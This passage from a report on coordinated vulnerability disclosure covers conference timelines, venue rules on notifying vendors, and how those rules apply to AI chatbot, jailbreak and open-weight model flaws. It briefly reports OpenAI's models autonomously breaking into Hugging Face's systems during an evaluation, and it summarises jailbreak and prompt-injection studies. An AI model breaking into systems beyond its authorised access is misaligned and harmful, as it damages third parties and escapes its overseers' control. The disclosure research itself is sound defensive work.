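In the three cases where the months of report and publication are both known, publication came roughly four to six months after the report, longer than the 90 days Project Zero allows. Only the Gemini attack waited for a conference, and it took at most about nine and a half weeks longer than either of the other two, possibly no longer at all. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that a talk necessarily rushes the vendor. In the Gemini case, the timing more likely hurt users, who waited longer for the details.

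No entry in the table clearly shows a vendor finishing a fix shortly before a talk, which would show that it was working to the conference date. Google may have finished its Gemini protections close to the talk, but it may equally have finished them in the spring. The evidence that talks set publication dates is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made vendors fix flaws sooner.

### OpenAI's talk on the Hugging Face break-in

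At the same Black Hat in August 2026, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI presented the company's account of a security incident. During an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The public already knew the outline of the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in July, according to Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, and described an autonomous system that had taken thousands of actions over one weekend. At first nobody knew whose model it was, but days later OpenAI said it was responsible. Hugging Face therefore decided when the incident became public, and OpenAI decided when to release the fuller account.

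Most speakers don't have the choice that OpenAI had. The ordinary call for the Las Vegas event had closed months before Hugging Face's announcement, so Black Hat appears to have added the talk late. An outside researcher with a flaw to report in July would normally have had to try the December event or one of the smaller programmes at DEF CON.

The talk also reached people much faster than the 2025 Briefings, whose recordings took months to reach YouTube. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, described it as a close look at the incident's timeline and details, and put its audience at over 500,000 views within a week. (Its author works with the two speakers, so the praise that accompanied the figure isn't independent.)

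OpenAI was describing its own failure, so it could decide when to speak and how much to include. In the other cases, a researcher decides when to describe a company's flaw, and the company has to be ready by then. Hugging Face had published its post-mortem before OpenAI did, so outsiders could compare the two accounts.

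## How the academic calendar sets publication dates

An academic paper about a flaw often goes online weeks or months before its authors present it. The venue may publish the paper soon after receiving the final version, and the authors can post their own copy online as a preprint at almost any time. A vendor that plans around the conference date may therefore have much less time than it expects.

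### From submission to the conference

The USENIX Security Symposium of August 2027 has two submission deadlines, which lead to different publication dates. The first was 25 August 2026. Authors heard about early rejections on 6 October, the remaining authors could submit rebuttals from 5 to 12 November, and decisions were due on 3 December. During those 100 days, the programme committee (the researchers who review and select papers) had to keep every submission confidential. A vendor would therefore know about a flaw only if the authors had told it or had already made the work public.

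Final versions of accepted papers are due by 14 January 2027, 142 days after the submission deadline. USENIX then posts the first-cycle papers on its website. It hasn't announced an exact day, but the public will probably be able to read about a flaw in one of these papers six or seven months before the symposium opens in Denver on 11 August.

The second submission deadline is 26 January 2027. Final versions are due on 3 June, but USENIX holds these papers until the first day of the symposium, 197 days after submission. The conference date therefore acts as a disclosure deadline for them, much as it does for a Black Hat talk. A vendor that hears about a flaw on the day of submission gets up to 55 more days before publication if the paper is in the second cycle rather than the first, for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

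### Asking USENIX to wait

First-cycle authors have until 11 February 2027 to ask USENIX for an embargo, which keeps the paper offline until 11 August, 351 days after submission. The request deadline falls ten weeks after the decisions, so authors can see how the vendor's repair is going before choosing whether to request one.

USENIX releases all embargoed papers on the first day of the symposium, in August. A vendor that needs one more month after January therefore gets about seven months, unless the authors post the paper themselves once the fix is out. If the fix still isn't ready in August, the vendor gets no more time.

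For the 2026 symposium, USENIX let authors specify whether an embargo should cover the paper, abstract, title or author list. Hiding a revealing title can matter as much for a paper as for a talk. Registered attendees could read the papers online before the symposium began, which is probably why authors in the second cycle could also request an embargo, even though the general public had to wait until opening day.

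### IEEE S&P publishes without waiting for the event

After accepting a paper for its 2027 symposium, IEEE S&P asks for the camera-ready version within a month and then publishes it immediately in a free online library. Its call for papers has no equivalent of the USENIX embargo. By the time the symposium opens in Montreal on 17 May 2027, a paper may have been public for months.

According to the call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, papers submitted on 5 June 2025 had a camera-ready deadline of 17 October, 134 days after submission and 213 days before the symposium opened. Papers submitted on 13 November 2025 had a camera-ready deadline of 17 April 2026, only 31 days before the opening. Each paper got a talk of roughly five to seven minutes and a poster.

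The table adds the two other leading security conferences, NDSS and CCS. The NDSS dates come from the symposium's 2027 call for papers, and the CCS dates come from sec-deadlines, an online list of conference dates. A dash marks a date these sources don't give.

| Venue and deadline | Submission | Final version due | Conference opens | Days from submission to final version | Days from submission to conference |
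|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027, first | 25 August 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 11 August 2027 | 142 | 351 |
| USENIX Security 2027, second | 26 January 2027 | 3 June 2027 | 11 August 2027 | 128 | 197 |
| IEEE S&P 2026, first | 5 June 2025 | 17 October 2025 | 18 May 2026 | 134 | 347 |
| IEEE S&P 2026, second | 13 November 2025 | 17 April 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 155 | 186 |
| NDSS 2027, summer | 6 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | – | 147 | – |
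| NDSS 2027, fall | 19 August 2026 | 6 January 2027 | – | 140 | – |
| ACM CCS 2026, first | 14 January 2026 | – | 15 November 2026 | – | 305 |
| ACM CCS 2026, second | 29 April 2026 | – | 15 November 2026 | – | 200 |

Every interval in the table is longer than Project Zero's 90 days, so a vendor has plenty of time if authors report the flaw when they submit and don't post a preprint. It may have less than 90 days if they wait. IEEE S&P normally requires authors to have told the vendor by the rebuttal deadline. With the 2026 dates, a vendor that heard about a flaw on the day the rebuttal text was due had 53 days until the camera-ready deadline in the first cycle and 59 in the second.

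A rejection can delay publication by months. These venues don't let authors submit a paper to two of them at once, and USENIX doesn't let authors resubmit a paper rejected in its first cycle to its second. Authors whose paper USENIX rejected on 3 December 2026 could still submit it by 11 December to ASIACCS, a conference that opens on 12 July 2027. If the paper came out only then, 321 days would have passed since its first submission, and the vendor would have gained about six months because reviewers rejected the paper.

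### Reviewers may receive the attack before the vendor has a fix

USENIX expects authors to share the code, data and models behind their results within three days of the submission deadline. For a paper about a flaw, these can include a working attack. Reviewers may then have the attack months before the vendor has a fix, or before the vendor knows about the flaw.

Authors can withhold artifacts if they explain why. USENIX's 2026 call let them do so if attackers might use a method before defences were in place. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to share artifacts with reviewers if at all possible, even if they don't plan to publish them. ACM CCS accepts responsible disclosure as a reason, but its reviewers may mark a paper down if they can't evaluate a central claim and find the explanation unconvincing. An author with an unfixed flaw therefore has some incentive to give reviewers the code.

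Reviewers have to keep what they receive confidential. CCS can remove reviewers from the committee for misusing artifacts and ban them from future service or submissions. It also forbids reviewers to upload any part of a paper to a public AI tool. USENIX and CCS require artifact links that don't track visitors, so that authors can't identify their reviewers. As a result, authors may not notice if a link leaks.

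The IEEE S&P committee for 2027 includes employees of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. They are not allowed to share submissions with colleagues, so a vendor can have staff on the committee without being officially told of a flaw in its own product. After acceptance, IEEE S&P offers an optional check of a paper's artifacts and can delay their release, for example when an exploit is under embargo. It won't check proprietary material that the authors never intend to release.

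Submissions to IEEE S&P shouldn't include full CVE identifiers, because these could reveal who wrote the paper. A CVE entry often leads to an advisory in which the vendor thanks the finder by name, as Anthropic thanked Novee. Authors can still write that the vendor has confirmed the flaw or that a CVE entry exists, but reviewers can't look up the entry to check this and have to rely more on the authors' account of the disclosure. The published version can include the identifier.

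### Preprints can come out first

Authors can share their findings before any of these publication dates. USENIX allows them to post a preprint, give talks, and disclose flaws to vendors or the public while the paper is under review. IEEE S&P also allows preprints, talks, and reports to vendors. NDSS discourages preprints but doesn't forbid them. A venue's embargo therefore restricts only what the venue itself publishes.

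The venues restrict publicity because reviewers aren't supposed to know whose paper they are reading. IEEE S&P tells authors not to advertise their results widely during review, although they can ask the chairs for an exception. NDSS can reject a widely advertised paper without reviewing it. So authors may post their paper on arXiv, the main preprint server, but hold back the website and press interviews until the decision. Until then, attackers who follow arXiv can read about the flaw, but ordinary users are unlikely to hear of it.

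Preprints matter even more in machine learning, where researchers commonly post papers on arXiv around the time they submit them to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the field's largest conferences. A flaw in an AI product usually becomes public with that posting. ICLR has also long put anonymous submissions online during review, so submitting a paper there can itself make a flaw public. Vendors that plan around the conference dates would often be months late. Even SaTML, a smaller conference on machine learning security, had 180 days between its September 2025 deadline and its opening in March 2026.

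### ChatGPT's training data

Nasr and colleagues (2023) timed the release of their ChatGPT preprint, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, to a fixed disclosure window rather than a conference date. They showed that outsiders could make ChatGPT repeat text from its training data, and recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200 in queries.

The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI 50 days later, on 30 August. It then gave the company 90 days, the same window as Project Zero's. The team evidently waited the full 90 days, since Language Log's *Extracting training data from LLMs* dates the arXiv paper to 28 November.

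By then, OpenAI had taken steps against the attack. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* quotes the researchers as believing it was now safe to publish, and 404 Media tried to repeat the attack and failed. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that its writer could still get a version of the model to misbehave through Microsoft's Azure cloud. This one informal test suggests that repairing ChatGPT didn't immediately protect every service that offered the same model, though it doesn't show how widespread the remaining problem was.

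The researchers also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they studied, including OPT, Falcon, Mistral and LLaMA. The researchers described the ChatGPT attack as specific to that model, so OpenAI needed the 90 days most.

### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate Rowhammer on an Nvidia graphics card with its own memory. Rowhammer is a known weakness in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip changes bits in neighbouring rows. On a card shared by several users, an attacker could change a single bit of someone else's image-recognition model and reduce its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

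The team reported the flaw to Nvidia on 15 January 2025, with its attack code and a draft of the paper. It later told Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud services might have been affected. Nvidia asked for an embargo until 12 August, 209 days after the report. That was the day before the USENIX Security Symposium opened, which suggests Nvidia chose the date with the conference in mind.

The public nevertheless heard about GPUHammer a month earlier. On 12 July, The Hacker News (2025) described the attack and reported that Nvidia had released its advisory that week. The paper appeared on arXiv the same month. It includes thanks to its reviewers, so it had already been through peer review. The researchers still planned to withhold the code until 12 August. The findings were therefore withheld for at most 178 days, and the full 209 days applied only to the code, which would have made the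 attack easier to copy.

Lin and colleagues say on their website that Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommended switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single changed bits. ECC was an existing setting, so Nvidia didn't need to write a patch for this advice. On the card they tested, ECC can slow AI models by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. Removing the underlying weakness would require a new memory design, which Nvidia could not have produced within a disclosure window of a few months.

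The main findings had been public for a month when the symposium began, so the conference didn't determine when the public learned of the flaw, though it may have determined when the code came out. USENIX listed the paper as a short presentation. Short talks lasted three minutes at the 2026 symposium, which followed the same format.

### Later attacks on Nvidia cards

Researchers at the University of Toronto, where the GPUHammer team works, published two more attacks in 2026. GPUThor, by Lin, Qu, Saileshwar and Aditya Rajeev, defeats the error correction that Nvidia recommended the year before. On four of Nvidia's workstation cards, it can give an ordinary user's program full control of the computer.

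The GPUThor team reported its findings to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division on 29 April 2026, according to CyberInsider (2026), and kept the work under embargo until Nvidia updated its guidance in August. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates Nvidia's notice to 21 August and the paper to 25 August, 118 days after the report. The team was to present the paper at ACM CCS, which opened on 15 November, 82 days after publication. Nvidia's updated guidance is the best explanation for the publication date.

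The academic calendar may instead have affected when the disclosure window started. The team told Nvidia on the day of the second submission deadline for CCS. The same pattern appears in GPUBreach, an attack that uses Rowhammer on a graphics card to take over the whole computer. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that the researchers told Nvidia and the cloud companies on 11 November 2025. That was two days before the second deadline for IEEE S&P 2026, where they later presented the work. Similarly, the GPUHammer researchers were still checking web references for their paper a week after they wrote to Nvidia.

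A likely reason is that authors who are about to submit have a draft and usually working code, which make the report more useful to the vendor. But if they confirmed the flaw much earlier, the vendor lost time while they finished the paper. All three cases come from one university, so they may reflect a local habit.

GPUBreach also had more than one venue. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) announced that the team would present an extension of the paper at Black Hat in August. *GPUBreach* (2026) had been on arXiv since May, so Nvidia couldn't treat the Black Hat talk as its deadline for the original findings. Any new findings in the extension could still have been published on a different date.

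## What venues require authors to tell vendors

If authors report a flaw by the time they submit their paper, the vendor usually has several months to fix it before the paper is published. The leading security conferences set different deadlines for this report, and they often revise their rules.

Some of the venues' rules are compulsory, and authors who break them need the organisers' permission or risk rejection. Others are expectations that authors may depart from if they can justify it, and the rest are advice. IEEE S&P, USENIX and ACM CCS all address authors' duty to vendors, but none currently guarantees a vendor a minimum number of days before publication.

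### IEEE S&P sets a last date

For its 2027 symposium, IEEE S&P requires authors to "disclose vulnerabilities no later than the rebuttal deadline" and strongly recommends doing so by submission. Authors who haven't told the vendor when they submit must explain why in the paper and describe what they plan to do. Those who can't meet the rebuttal deadline should email the programme chairs, who allow longer disclosure windows only in exceptional situations.

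Reviewers can treat a failure to disclose as grounds for rejection. IEEE S&P justifies this by noting that it has no conditional acceptance. The committee can't accept a paper on condition that its authors notify the vendor afterwards, so it has to judge from what they report in the submission and the rebuttal.

Some authors never reach the disclosure deadline, because IEEE S&P offers a rebuttal only to papers that survive the first round of reviewing. With the 2026 dates, authors learned of early rejections 46 days after submission in the first cycle and 67 days in the second. They could then submit the paper to another conference without having told the vendor. IEEE S&P expects all researchers to avoid gratuitous harm to users, but it has little power over authors whose paper it has already rejected. Authors who reached the rebuttal could wait until 81 days after submission in the first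 cycle, or 96 in the second, to tell the vendor.

### The 45-to-90-day window that IEEE S&P dropped

For 2024, IEEE S&P advised authors to tell the vendor 45 to 90 days before publication, citing CERT/CC's policy for the lower figure and Project Zero's for the higher. Authors didn't have to report a flaw before submitting, but they had to describe their disclosure plans in the paper. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood et al., 2024) quotes the same wording from the 2025 call. IEEE S&P reserved longer windows for exceptional cases, such as a vendor with convincing evidence that the flaw had been unknown and that getting the fix to everyone would take more time.

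IEEE S&P had dropped the window by the second cycle of 2026. Its call for papers, revised after the first cycle, contains the same rebuttal-deadline rule as the 2027 call, word for word.

The old guidance counted back from publication, which comes about a month after acceptance. Authors who waited for acceptance before reporting a flaw would normally have left the vendor only about 30 days. To give the vendor 45 days, they had to report the flaw about two weeks before they knew the decision.

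Under the new rule, the minimum time a vendor gets depends on the review calendar. The 2026 calendar left 53 or 59 days, slightly more than the old rule's lower figure and well short of 90. Vendors gained little guaranteed time, and could lose it if IEEE S&P shortened its calendar. The change makes more difference to reviewers. Before deciding on a paper, they can now find out whether its authors have told the vendor.

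### USENIX expects a report on discovery

In the ethics guidelines for its 2025 symposium, USENIX expected researchers to disclose flaws much earlier, "as soon as they are discovered", unless they had strong reasons not to. It reasoned that someone else might find the same flaw and that the vendor may need time to fix it.

Authors who preferred another timeline had to argue that the delay was better for users or for people in general. Wanting to keep the result secret until publication would not be enough. If authors hadn't disclosed a flaw before submission and had no convincing argument for waiting, USENIX could reject the paper or ask for a revision. But USENIX told authors that they didn't have to follow the guidelines precisely as long as they considered ethics thoroughly and acted ethically.

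By this standard, Nasr and colleagues would have needed to justify taking 50 days to tell OpenAI about the ChatGPT flaw. The IEEE S&P rule for 2027 would not require them to explain the delay if they told OpenAI before submitting their paper.

USENIX kept the expectation almost unchanged for 2026. It no longer offered major revisions, so rejection became the only stated penalty. It also told authors to state clearly whom they had told about the flaw and what happened as a result. If a flaw affects many organisations, USENIX suggests reporting it through a coordinator such as CISA, which could help researchers who find the same weakness in several companies' AI agents.

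USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 has no disclosure rule of its own. USENIX encourages authors to consult the 2026 guidelines and has made the ethics appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged". It expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for new or substantial risks of harm. Reviewers must still assess the ethics of every submission and may ask authors for more information. The committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

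In writing, USENIX has therefore gone from expecting prompt disclosure to advising it. Practice could change less, because many of the reviewers will know the 2026 guidelines and may keep applying them.

### ACM CCS, NDSS and the machine-learning conferences

ACM CCS requires any 2026 paper that analyses real-world vulnerabilities to include an ethics section describing how the authors reduced potential harm, and it can reject a paper without review for omitting one. CCS mentions responsible disclosure only as an example of how to reduce harm and sets no date for it. CCS follows the 2026 USENIX policy for detailed guidance, including its expectation that researchers report a flaw on discovery. CCS now relies on that policy more firmly than USENIX does for 2027.

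These rules may help explain why the University of Toronto researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor and GPUBreach so close to submission deadlines. Besides having a finished draft to send, researchers who want to satisfy reviewers have a reason to write to the vendor just before submitting. If that was the motive, the rules ensured that Nvidia heard about the flaws by submission, but not necessarily as soon as the researchers found them.

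The available evidence on NDSS is indirect. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) found that NDSS has mentioned ethics in its calls since 2015 and set up a research ethics committee in 2025. One of their interview questions names IEEE S&P and USENIX as conferences that explicitly recommend how to handle disclosure. It doesn't mention NDSS, which suggests that NDSS gave authors less guidance, but an interview question isn't a full survey of the rules.

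Cranor and colleagues give two examples of disclosure rules, both from security conferences. The rules they quote from machine-learning venues cover other duties. The 2023 NeurIPS code of ethics requires authors who work with human participants to go through their institution's review process, and asks for enough information to reproduce the results. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology, asks where data came from and whether the people involved consented. These provisions don't require authors to tell a company about a flaw in its chatbot. But Cranor and colleagues didn't search exhaustively, so machine-learning venues may have notification rules elsewhere.

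One rule did spread from machine-learning security to security research in general when IEEE S&P based its generative AI policy on one that SaTML wrote for 2026. Authors who use or study generative AI must justify doing so in a separate required field on the submission form. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot must therefore explain why the research involves generative AI and also answer the general questions about ethics and disclosure.

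| Venue | Status of the duty | When to tell the vendor | If authors haven't |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P 2024 and 2025 | Advised | 45 to 90 days before publication | Must describe their plan in the paper |
| IEEE S&P 2026 (revised call) and 2027 | Compulsory | By the rebuttal deadline, preferably by submission | Must contact the chairs; reviewers can reject |
| USENIX Security 2025 | Expected | On discovery | Rejection or revision possible without a convincing argument |
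| USENIX Security 2026 | Expected | On discovery | Rejection possible without a convincing argument |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Advised, through the 2026 guidelines | On discovery | Reviewers may ask for more; rejection on ethical grounds possible |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Ethics section compulsory; disclosure expected through the USENIX 2026 guidelines | On discovery | Rejection without review if the section is missing |

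### What the 2024 recommendations add

Cranor and colleagues wrote their recommendations for the Computing Research Association, a North American body that represents computing researchers. They suggest that conferences ask authors either to describe what they have done or will do to tell the affected parties, or to explain why they aren't disclosing and how else they are reducing harm. They also say that vendors should often get "sufficient time" to fix the flaw before publication, and that authors should sometimes withhold certain results until mitigation has succeeded.

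IEEE S&P goes further than this by setting a last date. But none of the current rules in the table ensures that the vendor has enough time, because they govern when it hears about the flaw, not how long it has before the flaw becomes public. An author could report a flaw on the day of the rebuttal deadline and post a preprint the next morning. IEEE S&P reviewers might well object that this exposed users to avoidable harm, and the USENIX guidelines warn against going public before reporting privately, but neither venue sets a minimum interval between the report and a preprint. Cranor and colleagues note that preprint servers provide less oversight than conferences, but leave the problem unsolved.

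### How the venues check

Venues first check what authors declare about their own work. For 2026, USENIX asked authors to attest that they had read its ethics guidance, that they believed their research and next steps were ethical, and that the paper had a suitable ethics appendix. None of these attestations directly addresses whether the vendor knows about the flaw. IEEE S&P's 2027 submission form has a required ethics field. Authors can enter "None", but S&P encourages them to explain how they reached that conclusion.

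Reviewers then flag papers that worry them. According to the committee chairs Hantke and colleagues interviewed, one or two members of the research ethics committee usually read a flagged paper and question its authors through the submission website. The committee recommends a decision, but the programme chairs make it. IEEE S&P draws its ethics committee from its programme committee. USENIX added philosophers to its ethics committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members. CCS has no central ethics committee and leaves such cases to the chairs of its subject tracks.

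IEEE S&P and USENIX set up the first of these committees in 2022. Interviewees partly linked them to "Hypocrite Commits", a paper IEEE S&P had accepted for 2021. "Hypocrite Commits" had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux developers without their consent. One senior interviewee thought the controversy only sped up a change already under way.

This system depends heavily on reviewers to flag missing disclosures. If they concentrate on the technical work instead, the ethics committee may never see the paper. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. The committee questions the authors, so any who falsely claimed to have told a vendor would probably get through, although the vendor could expose them after publication.

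Cranor and colleagues consider three ways of reviewing ethics. Using ordinary reviewers is simple, but they may lack the expertise or time. Senior committee members have more experience but may have too many papers. Cranor and colleagues recommend a separate committee, as at NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, because it can be small and draw on several disciplines, and only its members need thorough training. They also warn that people could abuse the extra step to delay a paper, so organisers should consider why someone has objected. A reviewer who works for the vendor of the flawed product, for example, would have an obvious motive to delay the paper.

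Hantke and colleagues also recommend that conferences publish how many ethics reviews they conduct and the broad outcomes. This would help outsiders judge whether the notification rules work. The researchers give no figure for papers rejected because the authors hadn't told a vendor, and junior researchers told them they knew little about how the ethics committees operate.

### What researchers think of the rules

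Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers (1998 to 2025) and 37 review forms (2019 onwards) from the four leading security conferences. They also interviewed ten senior researchers, who had chaired programme or ethics committees or subject tracks, and ten junior ones, mostly doctoral students. Two people coded the calls independently and agreed in 96.9% of cases, so the history of the written rules is fairly reliable. The interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is, and researchers who care about ethics may have been more willing to take part.

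Interviewees agreed that coordinated disclosure was crucial, and one called it probably the area where the field had the most experience. But some wanted exceptions, for example when a vendor had broken an earlier embargo or a hardware company needed years to change a product. The USENIX guidelines allow such exceptions if authors can justify them based on users' interests. IEEE S&P lets its chairs decide, which gives authors less certainty but also makes it harder for them to exempt themselves.

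Most interviewees regarded rejection as a last resort. They pointed out that authors can often make a missing disclosure during the rebuttal but can't undo harm to the participants in an experiment. This supports the IEEE S&P choice of deadline, although the vendor loses time while the authors wait. One ethics committee chair supported rejecting papers for failing to disclose if the call for papers had stated the requirement.

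A paper rejected on ethical grounds can still be published elsewhere. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper for this reason and another accept it. Two others weren't worried about rejected papers appearing at lesser venues, because such publications do little for a researcher's career. That may discourage researchers from resubmitting, but attackers can learn just as much from a paper at an obscure workshop.

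The most contested measure was the ethics discussion that USENIX made mandatory for 2025. USENIX's submission instructions required it to be in a separate section just before the references. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because this section was missing.

Figures from the programme chairs are consistent with that. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes them as saying that USENIX administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions that year for breaking its submission policies, 245 of them in the first cycle. If those 245 were more than 20% of first-cycle submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, and the 105 rejections in the second cycle were about 9% or less of that cycle's total. Authors therefore seem to have learned the new rules quickly. Because the rejections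 were for breaches of the submission policies in general, they don't show how many authors had failed to tell a vendor about a flaw. A paper without the required section may also have described an adequate disclosure elsewhere.

Several interviewees objected that such requirements encourage box-ticking. A senior researcher warned that strict enforcement could lead authors to do the minimum, and the paper compares this to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using language models to write the section. A former programme chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement. Others doubted it was worth the effort, since few submissions had ever raised serious ethical problems.

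Defenders replied that the most troubling papers often come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them, and that a voluntary section would miss these people. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them think about their research. The section is also a small burden, because USENIX gave authors an extra page and a short explanation is enough when a paper raises no concerns. One senior interviewee expected the copied text to be a temporary problem that reviewers could address in their comments. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory with clearly defined exceptions, and suggest a short checklist to help authors decide whether they qualify.

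The box-ticking objection is weaker for vendor notification than for ethics sections. Authors can copy a paragraph about weighing harms against benefits, but they can't truthfully say whom they told and what the vendor replied without contacting it. They could still send a vague report on the last permitted day, so a useful requirement would also include the date of the report. Venues could limit the requirement to papers that report a flaw in a real product, much as CCS limits its compulsory section to papers with potential ethical concerns. Most authors would then have nothing to fill in, and reviewers would still get the facts they need about the other papers.

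## Which AI flaws the notification duty covers

The disclosure rules at security conferences apply to "vulnerabilities". A bug that shows one customer's chats to another clearly counts. It's less obvious whether a jailbreak counts, or a weakness in a model that its developer gave away two years ago. One way to decide is to check whether the reasons for telling vendors before publication apply to the flaw.

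### The argument for notifying

The argument has four premises:

1. Publishing the finding exposes people to harm, because attackers can learn from it.
2. The author can identify someone who is able to reduce that exposure.
3. Private notice gives that party time to act before attackers read the paper.
4. Waiting costs less than it saves.

The harm caused by waiting matters only when deciding how long an author should hold the paper back. A short report takes very little effort, so an author may have a duty to warn the vendor even with no duty to delay publication. Delay does more harm because users don't learn that they are at risk, other researchers can't work on defences, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

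The table applies the premises to four examples.

| Example | Does publication expose people? | Who can reduce the exposure? | Does private notice help? | Is it worth waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in a hosted assistant | Yes | The vendor | Yes | Yes, until the fix |
| Jailbreak of a known type | Slightly | The vendor, in part | Somewhat | Rarely for long |
| Attack on an open-weight model | Yes | The developer, for new versions; operators, for their own applications | A little | Only if a better version is coming |
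| Attack on a published academic defence | Only if someone uses the defence | Its inventors and any users | Mainly for checking the result | Usually not |

### A bug in a hosted assistant

All four premises hold for the chat-leaking bug. Attackers can use a published description to find the flaw, and only the vendor can change the software on its servers. Vendors can sometimes make repairs very quickly. OpenAI fixed AgentForger four days after Zenity reported it, and waiting for a repair that fast barely delays publication.

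Prompt injection in the same assistant is a harder case. The vendor can block the route the researcher found, but the model may still follow hidden instructions that arrive by another route. Notifying the vendor reduces the exposure without ending it, which is enough to justify warning the vendor and waiting a limited time before publishing.

It can also be unclear who the vendor is. Many assistants run on another company's model, and the flaw may be in the model, in the product built around it or in the connection between them. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or disclose which models they use. Until vendors do so, a researcher who can't tell where the flaw is should probably write to both companies.

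### A jailbreak of a known type

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, used one AI model to press three others, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with harmful requests for up to ten rounds. The tested models complied in four of the 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley told none of the companies before publishing, because "no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The successful attempts presented the request as legitimate work, such as academic research, an approach earlier papers had already described.

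There is a good case for this decision. Attackers and vendors could already read about the approach, and vendors have no patch that would remove the weakness. Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the prompts that worked, so the paper gave attackers little new help. If everyone who confirmed a known weakness had to report it, vendors would have to sort through many reports with nothing new in them.

But a vendor can know about a type of attack without knowing which examples still work on its current model. The vendors might have wanted to know that three of the four successes came in the first round. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. Prompts that could help attackers could probably also help a vendor, which could add them to its tests or train its next model to refuse them. Prior publication is therefore a good reason not to delay the paper, but it does little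 to justify keeping the prompts from the vendors.

Other researchers have notified vendors about jailbreaks. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its team told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, before submitting the paper. The team also provides a database of prompt templates so that others can reproduce the work. Owiredu-Ashley, by contrast, withheld prompts from both the public and the vendors. A researcher could be more cautious than either by sending the prompts to the vendors and leaving them out of the paper.

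OpenAI received the full results and prompt templates from *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) before publication. The paper still argues that secrecy would have limited security benefit, since anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. This fits the four premises well for most jailbreaks, where the vendor should hear first but a long wait achieves little. The case for waiting is stronger if a jailbreak is new, works reliably and unlocks something very dangerous, because publication then helps attackers more.

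### An attack on an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can release a safer version but can't fix the copies people already have. Notifying the developer of a jailbreak therefore provides almost no protection, since an attacker who wants harmful answers can keep using the old version.

Notice can do more if the attack threatens people who use an application built on the model. Suppose a shop uses an open-weight model to answer customers' emails, and a hidden instruction can make the model reveal other customers' orders. If warned, the shop could switch models or restrict what the model can access. But the researcher usually doesn't know which shops use the model, and the developer may not either. To warn them all, the developer would have to announce the problem publicly, which would also inform attackers. Private notice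 is therefore useful mainly because it gives the developer time to prepare a new version or advice to release with the paper.

Even a public warning may not be enough. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a gap between the security advisories for individual models on Hugging Face and how developers build those models into applications.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers do their best to alert the model's provider or the platform hosting it. For a model from a small team, it suggests emailing the model paper's authors or opening an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face. An issue on a public project is normally visible to everyone, so a researcher who wants to keep the details private should use it only to ask for a contact.

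### An attack on a published academic defence

Much research on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend machine learning systems, concerns methods rather than products. One team publishes a defence, and another shows how to get around it. If no product uses the defence, breaking it exposes no users, and there is no vendor to notify.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) wrote that this field worked under "a zero notification paradigm", in which researchers tended to publish without warning the people who developed or used the algorithm they had attacked. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, predicted that this habit would clash with the security field's custom of telling vendors first.

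Spring and colleagues also explained why notification was difficult. CERT/CC had published a note on a weakness in models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Nobody owns gradient descent, so the nearest thing to a vendor is the researchers who first described it, but Spring and colleagues thought it made little sense to hold them responsible for maintaining it. There was also no list of which products used which algorithms, so a researcher couldn't work out which companies to tell.

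But some researchers did give notice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines 13 defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. All 13 came from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and the team got around every one. Before submitting its paper, the team contacted each defence's authors and offered them code or examples so they could check the result. The authors acknowledged that the attacks worked for 12 of the defences, and didn't reply to the first message about the other.

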